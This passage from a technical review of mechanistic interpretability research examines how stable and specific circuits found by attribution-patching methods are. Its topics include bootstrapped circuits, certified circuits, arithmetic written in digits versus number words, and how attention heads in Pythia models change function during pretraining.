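A failure to find specialised circuits is informative only if the method can find them when they exist. To test this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token of the prompt, the model must either copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence, as before, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer broke only the copying rule, and disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers broke only the memorised one, so the two rules depended on different components.

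The same procedure distinguished the circuits for the two rules in these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. But the two mechanisms are very different, since one needs attention and the other needs MLP blocks. The control therefore doesn't establish that the procedure would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts, as they might in a large pretrained model.

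Band-specific edges help accuracy slightly more on their own band in every model, by 0.016 to 0.029, and the difference is statistically significant. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resample ablation, because it largely disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation leaves the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so there is hardly any room for a difference. Under mean ablation the advantage isn't significant either, yet the estimates for those three models are 0.05 to 0.07, larger than under resampling. A slight specialisation by frequency therefore remains possible. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

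In another test, Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another. In models above 70M, the output followed the prompt that the stream was copied from at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This test doesn't depend on ACDC, but it is weaker than it appears, because in three of the five models the reported layer was the last one. The stream there already contains the finished answer, so copying it reveals little about how the model found that answer.

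The circuit search could not capture some differences because it made one decision per edge for all token positions, and position was what mattered in S2 hacking. Word frequency also affected how early the models reached their answer, which happened 78–90% of the way through the layers for low-frequency words and 61–72% of the way through for high-frequency words. The extracted circuits reproduced this delay for low-frequency words, but its cause is unknown.

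Finally, Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, with a noun of the opposite number in between. Across the three bands that they could match for word length, band-specific edges helped 94–99% as much on other bands as on their own. Only the 410M model had a significant own-band advantage, of 0.019. The edges common to at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Rare words did not consistently need larger circuits here, and the direction of the uneven transfer reversed in four of the five models. The larger circuits for rare words and the original direction of transfer are therefore specific to the copying task.

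### How noisy the scores are

Other methods besides ACDC have this problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. A search averages each edge's score over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages. A different sample of prompts will change the averages and may change the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's score was typically about half its mean. With EAP's gradient approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

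Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but not enough for every edge. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. An error of this size hardly matters for an edge scoring far above the cutoff, but it can determine whether an edge near the cutoff gets into the circuit. Most of Makou and colleagues' band-specific edges were marginal in this way. When they ranked all edges by EAP-IG score, 59–84% of the band-specific edges fell below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while the edges common to all conditions ranked well above it.

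To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets for each task by drawing examples from the original dataset with replacement, then used each one to search for a circuit. They tested three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561. It was 0.790 when the datasets were newly generated and 0.799 when the prompts were paraphrased.

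Resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than writing new ones did. This is surprising because, in theory, bootstrap samples and fresh samples of the same size should vary by about the same amount. Méloux and colleagues think the result suggests that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, even though individual edges fluctuate. Part of the difference may arise because they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the averages cover different tasks.

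The settings of the discovery method affect the circuit even more than the sample of inputs does. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two configurations that differed in how they combined scores and replaced activations. One circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, and their overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better.

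Their IOI results in the same model are weaker evidence for an equivalence class, because those circuits, which had between 3 and 12 edges, gave different answers from the model on 69–82% of prompts. Disagreement between circuits that mostly fail doesn't mean that the model has many good ones. Makou and colleagues make the stronger case, because their circuits also differed but nearly all worked. Méloux and colleagues say that unstable estimates are consistent with there being no unique circuit but don't prove it, since more data or better approximations might remove some of the instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. Their own average was 0.561.

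### Circuits that fit every task

So circuits can do the same job even when their edges are quite different. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested the converse, whether circuits with the same components necessarily have something important in common, and they don't. It used six tasks (addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of a school science exam) and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

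They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task by keeping the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit S then consists of all units that appear in at least half of these individual circuits. Consistency, which they measure as reuse, is the average share of an individual circuit C_i that also belongs to the task circuit:

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|.

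Specificity concerns what happens when an experimenter disables the task circuit. If D(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A after disabling task B's circuit, then

specificity gap for A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B.

A gap of zero means that disabling a task's own circuit harms performance on that task no more than disabling another task's circuit does. Li and Subramani measured both properties for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for single neurons inside MLP blocks. They searched for circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal from a modified backward pass.

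| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent across examples but barely specific to a task. An individual addition problem uses most of the components in the addition circuit, but disabling the circuit for science questions damages addition nearly as much as disabling the addition circuit does. Neuron circuits are much more specific to a task, but most of their neurons change from one example to the next.

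Part of the result for components follows from how few of them there are. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains about 23 components. The EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models are over 93% MLP blocks, and any two circuits of that size and composition must share most of their components, whatever the tasks. Disabling most of a model's MLP blocks is also likely to damage almost any ability. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belong to the circuits for all six tasks. One of these heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whatever words matter for the task.

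This qualifies earlier claims that tasks share an algorithm because their circuits overlap. Li and Subramani mention a study of GPT-2 medium in which the circuits for IOI and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads. But their own experiments don't refute that finding, because it concerned heads, and very few of the components shared by all six tasks in Llama are heads.

Low neuron reuse doesn't mean that neuron circuits are random. If each example's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits, and reuse would be zero. A reuse of 3.9% corresponds to roughly 900 to 1,400 recurring neurons in these models, and for most tasks disabling them did more harm than disabling a random set of the same size. IOI was an exception, since disabling its neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy. Li and Subramani also tried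 sparse features, which are directions in a model's activations that a second network learns to pick out because they tend to have a single meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The search method affected the circuit more than the task did. Component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which makes all its circuits look alike and probably explains some of this contrast. Someone comparing circuits from the two methods could mistake a difference between the methods for a change in the model's mechanism.

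### A guarantee of stability

If marginal edges cause most of the trouble, a method could leave them out. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure that can be added to any search method. The procedure deletes each example from the dataset at random with probability p, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component or edge enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. If it is absent from more than that share, the procedure certifies it as outside the circuit. Otherwise the procedure abstains and leaves it out of the circuit.

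The guarantee covers up to r changes to the original dataset, where each change adds, deletes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋,

with the brackets meaning "round down". The reasoning behind it is short. Suppose someone replaces r examples. In a run that happens to delete all r of them, the search sees exactly what it would have seen before. This happens with probability pʳ, so the replacements can change an edge's share of the runs by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge with a share above τ therefore stays above one half as long as 1 − pʳ is no more than τ − 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

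Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 as defaults in experiments on image models. With these values, one change can move the share by at most 0.40, within the margin of 0.45, but two could move it by 0.64, so the guarantee covers only one changed example. They report values of r up to 59 with larger datasets, but by the formula this requires deleting more than 98.8% of the examples in every run, so the search must still work on only about 1% of the examples.

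Their theorem states that the decision on a certified edge stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, for every dataset within r changes. The formula supports the slightly weaker claim that the decision won't reverse from "in" to "out". It keeps the edge's share above one half, but the share could still drop below τ, and the procedure would then abstain on the new dataset.

The guarantee also assumes that the model, the search method, its settings and the way of corrupting prompts stay fixed, and that the order of the examples doesn't affect the search. Swapping all the common words in a copying dataset for rare ones would change every example, which is far beyond any r in the paper. A search method with a consistent bias could also easily have its results certified. If EAP-IG selects the same MLP blocks for every task, those blocks will appear in nearly all runs, and the procedure will certify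 them.

Whether certified circuits work better has to be tested separately. In GPT-2 small they reached the same perfect accuracy as ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. On a harder version of IOI, with prompts unlike those used in the search, certified circuits scored 0.91 and ordinary ones 0.85. Anani and colleagues count this as better generalisation, but the full model scored only 0.79. The gap between circuit and model was even larger for an image model tested on photographs chosen to be difficult, where the full model was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits 94%. Circuits that do so much better than the model may be useful classifiers, but they don't explain why the model gets these cases wrong. The IOI circuit also outperformed the full model on Nainani and colleagues' reworded prompts.

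### A stable circuit that doesn't transfer far

Some circuits are quite stable without a certificate. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. They scored each model by the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred inanimate nouns. They then used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 in each of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

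For each model, they had kept only the sentence pairs that it handled correctly, between 4,300 and 4,734 out of 9,532. To check whether the circuits depended on this selection, they searched again using only the 3,076 pairs that all four models handled correctly. The old and new circuits had an overlap of 0.854 in GPT-2, 0.836 in Llama, 0.908 in Gemma and 0.701 in Qwen. Qwen's overlap was lower mostly because its new circuit was smaller, with 8,836 connections compared with 12,017 in the old one. This size difference limited the overlap to at most 0.74, and 97% of the new circuit's connections were already in the old one.

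This was a mild change of dataset, because the smaller set lies entirely within each model's original set and all the sentences have the same form. When Punzo and colleagues only drew different samples for the search, they got overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. Still, these circuits are far more stable than the ones Méloux and colleagues found by bootstrapping. It may have helped that the more stable circuits each contain more than a thousand connections, and that the search used 500 examples on which the model had a clear preference.

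A circuit can be stable across samples and still depend heavily on the kind of sentence and answer used to find it. Punzo and colleagues tested the four circuits on passive sentences from another dataset, first with the same nouns as possible answers. Llama's circuit preferred the right kind of noun 91% of the time, but Qwen's did so 33% of the time, compared with 84% for the full model. When they also replaced the nouns with names of people, places and organisations, the four circuits scored between 5% and 52%, while the full models scored between 84% and 94%.

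### From a different circuit to a different mechanism

Punzo and colleagues also ran a new search on their original sentences, with names as the possible answers. In Llama, 1,272 of the new circuit's 1,358 connections were also in the original circuit, which had 16,806. The overlap score was only 0.075, almost entirely because the circuits differ so much in size. The low score therefore doesn't show that the two mechanisms are unrelated.

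A failed transfer can also mislead. In the 1.4B Pythia model, circuits found on common words do worse on rare words than circuits found on rare words. Rai and colleagues would count that as a failed transfer, as they did for many IOI variants, but the experiments with added edges revealed no separate mechanism for either kind of word. Transfer can fail in one direction simply because the search keeps more redundant edges on one dataset than on the other. Edges that help on one kind of input but not the other, as in the models trained on two rules, are much harder to explain away.

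The amount of overlap can't be used to tell which of these is the case. Within each Pythia model, Makou and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much two circuits overlap and how well they transfer. Correlations that looked strong when they pooled the five models often vanished or reversed within individual models, because larger models differ from smaller ones in nearly every respect. Overlap can still be informative in other settings. For example, de Varda and colleagues use it to predict accuracy in arithmetic.

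A structural difference between circuits may come from the inputs, the settings or chance. To count as evidence of two mechanisms, it should be larger than the difference between repeated searches on equivalent inputs, and each circuit's distinctive edges should help mainly on its own inputs. Franco and colleagues' IOI circuits meet the first condition, since they divided cleanly by name order across 15 wordings, which noise would be unlikely to produce. Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the circuits meet the second. Their evidence also concerns differences in the signals that a head receives, which Makou and colleagues' circuits could not have shown because their smallest parts are connections between whole components.

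## Arithmetic written in digits and in words

In Makou and colleagues' copying task, the larger models succeeded on every kind of input, and the overlap between two circuits barely predicted how well they transferred. Arithmetic allows a different test, because models that add well in digits often fail on the same sums in words. De Varda and colleagues asked whether models solve sums written in words when they use the same circuit as for digits.

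Earlier work gave some reason to expect shared circuitry. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of digits, number words and months, and found that several attention heads mattered for all three. For example, removing head 9.1 from the circuit cut performance by 35% on digits, 28% on number words and 43% on months.

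### The same problems in four formats

De Varda and colleagues wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with two or three numbers of two or three digits. Each problem appears in digits ("44 + 22 ="), English ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish and Italian. They tested 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Before each problem, the model saw one worked example in the same format.

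The median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Every model did best in digits, and none did better in Spanish than in English or better in Italian than in Spanish.

Larger models can have similar trouble. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other numeral scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai, and tested four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy fell by roughly 66–87% on average, yet the same models correctly converted such numerals into ordinary digits 77–92% of the time. The most effective remedy was a table in the prompt matching each digit to its familiar form. These models could read most of the numerals and do arithmetic, but often failed to combine the two. This might happen if a model doesn't use its usual arithmetic circuit, though Reddy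 and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals.

### Tracing the answer the model gives

Attribution patching usually measures which units favour the correct answer over a wrong one. In Italian, where the models are nearly always wrong, this would find units that could have produced the right answer, not the ones behind the answer the model gave. De Varda and colleagues therefore use the model's own answers. They pair each problem x with a version x′ in which every plus is a minus and every minus a plus, and record the model's answers ŷ and ŷ′, right or wrong. The model's preference for the first answer when it reads a prompt z is

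m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z).

They rescale this as

M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′)),

so that M is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the flipped one. The score of unit i is then

score_i = (a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) · ∂M/∂a_i,

where a_i is the unit's activation at the last token of the prompt, and the slope comes from the flipped prompt. Suppose a model answers 68 to "44 + 22" and 20 to "44 − 22". Both answers are wrong, but the scores still identify the units that move the model from 20 to 68. The method has to skip a problem if the model gives the same answer to both versions, or if the versions differ in their number of tokens.

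The circuit for a format is the 1% of MLP units with the highest average scores. De Varda and colleagues compare the other formats with the digit circuit using two measures. Overlap is the Jaccard index between a verbal format's circuit and the digit circuit. Loading is the sum of a single problem's scores over the units in the digit circuit. A loading of 0.3 means that giving these units their values from the original prompt, while the model reads the flipped one, should restore about 30% of the model's preference.

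| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Models where loading significantly predicts success | Median correlation of loading with success in those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) | 12 of 13 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) | 11 of 13 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) | 9 of 13 | 0.29 |

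### How much the circuits share

In every model, the circuit for a format overlaps more with the digit circuit when the model handles that format better. The overlaps are still low. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.145 share about a quarter of their units, and at 0.069 they share about an eighth.

This is still far more than the 0.005 expected by chance, and more than unrelated tasks usually share at this level of detail. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between neuron circuits for different tasks, except between the easy and hard halves of the same science exam.

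De Varda and colleagues don't report the overlap between two digit circuits found on separate halves of the problems, which we would need to judge how low 0.145 is. Rai and colleagues report a comparable figure for circuits made of edges. Circuits found on two halves of the same dataset had an overlap of 0.58, while random sets of edges had an overlap of 0.026. Rai and colleagues also compared sums such as "10 + 50 =" with questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", which also use digits. The circuits for these two formats had an overlap of only 0.35, yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered at least 97% of both kinds correctly. A model's circuits can therefore differ considerably between two formats even when it does well on both.

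The correlations across models are based on 13 data points. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian, so the results don't show that the correlation is different for Italian. Model size could also explain some of the correlation, if larger models are both better at verbal arithmetic and more likely to reuse units.

It is also unclear whether the low overlap causes failure or results from it. Because the scores come from the model's own answers, the Italian circuit mostly describes how the model arrives at wrong answers. Averaging makes the direction of influence harder to determine. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on an equal mixture of sums and questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the box questions, although the circuit for sums alone scored −0.17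 on the box questions. A circuit averaged over solved and failed problems could similarly blend different mechanisms.

### Which problems the model solves

Comparing individual problems within one model avoids some of these difficulties, because model size and format stay fixed. In every combination of model and language with at least 30 solved problems, the solved problems had higher loadings on average than the failed ones. The correlation is moderate, at 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variance in whether the model gets a problem right.

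Low loading predicts failure more reliably than high loading predicts success. When a model barely used its digit circuit on a verbal problem, its accuracy was close to zero. When it used the circuit more, it was more often right, but the result was harder to predict. A model can use the circuit and still fail for another reason, perhaps because it misread a number word. Even on problems written in digits, the median model gets one in eight wrong.

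This asymmetry arises partly because the models rarely succeed. For the median model in Italian, predicting failure on every problem would be 93% accurate without any circuit analysis.

Because loading is only a linear estimate, de Varda and colleagues also ran the patching experiment itself on all 13 models. Restoring the digit circuit's activations recovered more of the preference on problems that the model solved. The correlation between recovery and solving the problem was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and significant in 32. It was much weaker for random units from the same layers.

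This confirms that the digit circuit's units influence the model's choice between its two answers. It doesn't show that making a model use them more would correct its mistakes, because the patch only moves activations between two versions of a problem in the same format. Comparing these units with the most important units for a task without any arithmetic would have been a stricter test than comparing them with random ones.

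Two more experiments, both on Llama-3.1-8B, help explain why the digit circuit works as a reference. In the first, de Varda and colleagues extracted one circuit from 1,600 digit problems the model had solved and another from 400 it had failed. Loading on the circuit from the solved problems correlated with success at 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. For the circuit from the failed problems, the correlations were −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10. That circuit came from a quarter as many problems, so noise may explain some of the difference.

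The second experiment used problems chosen so that the model had solved 80% in each format. Every format's circuit then predicted success in every other format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. So digits are special only in that the models usually answer correctly when problems are written in them. This makes it possible to find a useful reference circuit without an answer key.

### Simpler ways to predict errors

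De Varda and colleagues also compared loading with four other predictors on Llama-3.1-8B. Two were probes, small classifiers trained on the model's activations for 2,000 problems written in digits to predict whether its answer would be right. The other two measured the model's confidence: the average log-probability of its answer, and the entropy of its next-token probabilities just before the answer, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens.

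Loading predicted correctness at least as well as both probes, and adding it to the other predictors improved the prediction in all three languages. Entropy did better than loading, accounting for 11.9% of the variance in correctness in English (against 11.0% for loading), 20.4% in Spanish (against 5.3%) and 11.1% in Italian (against 6.0%). Entropy also needs only one run of the model and no reference circuit, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust. Measuring loading as well can improve the prediction and show whether an uncertain answer goes with little use of the digit circuit.

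However, confidence can become a worse guide when inputs change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on several tasks, including IOI, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first found the directions in the residual stream that represent whether the model should output the first or second name. To check a new prompt, they copied its activation along these directions into prompts the model was known to solve. If the output changed as the algorithm requires, the model had probably computed the position correctly on the new prompt too.

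When Huang and colleagues changed the language of the prompts, accuracy on IOI fell from 98% to 83%. Their test still scored correct answers above incorrect ones 99.7% of the time. The model's confidence was higher for the correct answer 76.7% of the time, down from 93.5% on ordinary prompts. Across ten kinds of altered input, the test was the best predictor in eight. It was no better than confidence on ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Researchers know only a small part of the mechanism models use to answer those questions.

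Huang and colleagues' method checks a step of the algorithm, while overlap and loading only measure the use of the same units. The method works best when the algorithm is already known, and de Varda and colleagues haven't worked it out for arithmetic. Their circuits also cover only MLP units at the last token, which leaves out the attention heads and everything the model does at earlier tokens to read the number words. Two formats could therefore share these units and still differ in the rest of the procedure.

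### Circuit stability

A related approach compares a model's circuits for different parts of one task, without choosing a reference format. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) illustrates this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A model that has learned one general procedure can apply it to strings of any length, but one that learns a separate procedure for each length must fail beyond some length because it can store only so many. Comparing a model's circuits on short and longer strings could reveal this problem before the model is given strings long enough to make it fail.

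Sun's definition starts from a soft circuit, which gives every edge a score and doesn't divide edges into those inside and outside the circuit. The score of edge e is

c(e) = E[ L(M₋ₑ(x), y) − L(M(x), y) ],

where M is the model, M₋ₑ is the model without that edge, and L scores an output against the right answer y. It is the average change in L when the edge is ablated.

The researcher then divides the task into subtasks, such as one for each string length, and finds a soft circuit for each. Sun compares two soft circuits by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if they rank all edges in the same order. A model is ε-circuit stable if

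E[ ρ(c_s, c_s′) ] > ε,

where s and s′ are subtasks drawn at random, with common subtasks more likely to be drawn. If the researcher considers several ways of dividing the task, the one with the lowest average counts. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if their own correlation is at least α.

Soft circuits need no cutoff, so they avoid the problem of marginal edges. But rank correlation gives every edge equal weight. In a model with tens of thousands of edges, random changes in the order of the unimportant ones can lower the correlation even when the few important ones rank similarly.

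The first of Sun's three case studies, none of which covered parity, was on addition in Gemma-2-2B. It had 64 subtasks, one for each ordered pair of number lengths from one to eight digits. At α = 0.4, all 64 belonged to a single family. At α = 0.6, they split into about five families, and sums with the longer number first were in a different family from sums with the longer number second. On 1,000 problems per subtask, swapping the two lengths also changed the model's accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, and the model tended to do better with the longer number first.

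Accuracy fell smoothly within a family as the numbers got longer. Sun fitted exponential curves to two families and reported an R² above 0.99, so the curves account for nearly all the variation in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only about eight subtasks.

The second case study tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Boolean expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding parentheses never changes the result. The model still used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", parentheses can change the result. The circuits differed here too, but accuracy held steady. Sun concludes that different circuits are a bad sign only where the task calls for the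 same computation. Researchers therefore can't predict failure from a low stability score unless they already know which subtasks should share a circuit.

In the third case study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had to judge whether statements about sports, such as a claim that a footballer scored a touchdown, were true or false. Sun split the statements at random into five groups and compared the groups' circuits with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly increased accuracy and stability in both models.

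Random groups don't differ in the skills they require, so this result shows how much the circuit varies from sample to sample, as Sun acknowledges. Also, the scores may be steadier simply because a written-out chain of reasoning has many more tokens than a one-word verdict.

Sun's measure also treats two sets of edges as different even if they carry out the same algorithm. Sun defends this by arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms has a longer description and so a weaker theoretical guarantee of generalising. But Makou and colleagues' larger models copied well despite having many interchangeable edges.

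## The same circuits through pretraining and across model sizes

The comparisons so far changed the prompts but not the model's weights. Tigges and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and followed circuits through pretraining, when every weight changes. They used the Pythia models because all sizes learned from the same data and each has 154 public checkpoints, covering 300 billion tokens of training. They measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in the six models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

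They chose four tasks that even small models can do: IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement, and gendered pronouns. In the pronoun task, the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" rather than "she". Each task had 70 or 200 prompts. At every checkpoint they scored the edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

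They searched for the circuit again at each checkpoint and examined whether the same components took part and whether the model carried out the same algorithm. They therefore didn't test whether a circuit found at one checkpoint is still faithful when run with the weights of a later one.

### Heads that change function

The components can change during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 started to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Successor heads make the next item in a sequence more likely, such as "12" after "11", which helps with Greater-Than. The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost this function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 showed more successor behaviour. The model's performance on both tasks held steady throughout.

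*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists four name-mover heads in the finished IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, all in layers 8 to 10. Someone who found head 4.6 at 20 billion tokens and planned to disable it to weaken name copying would have had the wrong head 10 billion tokens later. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, the compensation seen in GPT-2's backup heads, may help keep performance steady, but they do not determine the mechanism.

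They also compared whole circuits between checkpoints by node overlap. Circuits in the larger models changed less, while those in the 70M and 160M models fluctuated, and the gendered-pronoun circuit could change a lot even late in training. These overlaps are hard to interpret because a new search returns a somewhat different circuit even when the model hasn't changed. Rai and colleagues, for example, found average edge overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between variants of one task in one model. The evidence about heads 4.6, 5.9 and 11.0 is firmer because it comes from tests of what each head does rather than from its place in a search result.

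### Whether the algorithm persists

To find out if the algorithm survives when the heads change, Tigges and colleagues classified the heads by function at each checkpoint. They then used path patching to calculate, for each step of the IOI circuit,

ratio = effect of the heads of the expected type / effect of all heads that could act at that step.

At the last step, the expected types are name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads, and the ratio uses their direct effect on the logit difference. A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier word that the model is already likely to predict and makes that word less likely. For the step before, the ratio uses the effect of S-inhibition heads on the name-mover heads. For the earliest step, it uses the effect of induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition heads. A step's ratio would fall if other kinds of heads took over that step.

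Tigges and colleagues calculated the ratios at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after its circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints for the larger models, up to 2.8B. The ratios were generally above 50%, and the one for the last step was above 70%. None shifted sharply when individual heads changed function.

This is good evidence that the final step stays the same. The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker, since at a ratio of 50%, heads that fit no category account for half of the effect. The test for the earliest step is also lenient, because any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score can count. Pooling these two types of head hides a difference between models, since the 160M circuit has no duplicate-token heads but the larger models' circuits do. A model that swapped one type for the other during training could keep the same ratio.

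Tigges and colleagues ran this test only on IOI. For the other three tasks, they tracked performance, circuit size and overlap, and for Greater-Than they also tracked the relevant heads. These measurements don't establish that the steps of the computation stayed the same. They warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### Before the circuit forms

The ratios start only once every type of head has appeared in the circuit. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) covers the period just before that in the 160M, 410M and 1B Pythia models. On IOI, all three models go through a phase in which they rank the wrong name above the right one. The 160M model reached its low point after about 4 billion tokens, when it ranked the right name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, although its predictions of ordinary text improved throughout this phase. Nine other training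 runs of that model had the same dip.

The dip occurs because some heads already copy the repeated name to the output, but the head that later suppresses this name still does almost nothing. To test the first half of this explanation, Dahiya and Blondin selected the harmful heads on one set of prompts. On other prompts, they replaced these heads' output with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. The logit difference improved by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M and 0.38 in the 1B.

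For the second half, they took the head that does most to suppress the repeated name at the end of training and traced it back through training. In the 160M model this is head 8.9. At the low point it gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention, and a thousand training steps later it gave 85%. They then transplanted the head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In the 410M and 1B models, the transplant moved it 68% and 41% of the way, respectively. The early models must therefore already have supplied much of the input that the finished head works on.

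During this phase, the effect of an intervention can change sign. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with its value from a prompt that had a different name in that position. In the 160M model, this raised the logit difference by 0.95 at the low point and lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. They found related reversals in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, in two GPT-2 training runs and in OLMo-1B, although the early effect in OLMo-1B was only 0.04.

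These results are consistent with the stability that Tigges and colleagues report, which begins later in training, but they limit how far back it extends. A finding from a finished model can be wrong about an early checkpoint even when the same position in the prompt matters in both.

### What becomes of the heads that drop out

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right position at least 50 times as strongly as to the others.

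Each model could continue repeated sequences early in training, but the heads responsible changed. The Jaccard overlap between the first and final sets of induction heads was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. OLMo's overlap is low only because two more heads joined the single original head, but in OLMoE the two strongest early heads lost the induction pattern almost completely.

Xu then disabled the heads that had dropped out to test whether they still affected accuracy. In Pythia, disabling three such heads lowered accuracy on repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit had just formed, but made no difference by the end of training. All three had become attention sinks, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads became duplicate-token heads. Disabling one of them, head 6.1, still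 lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the end of training, a large share of the final models' accuracy of about 4–5% on these artificial sequences.

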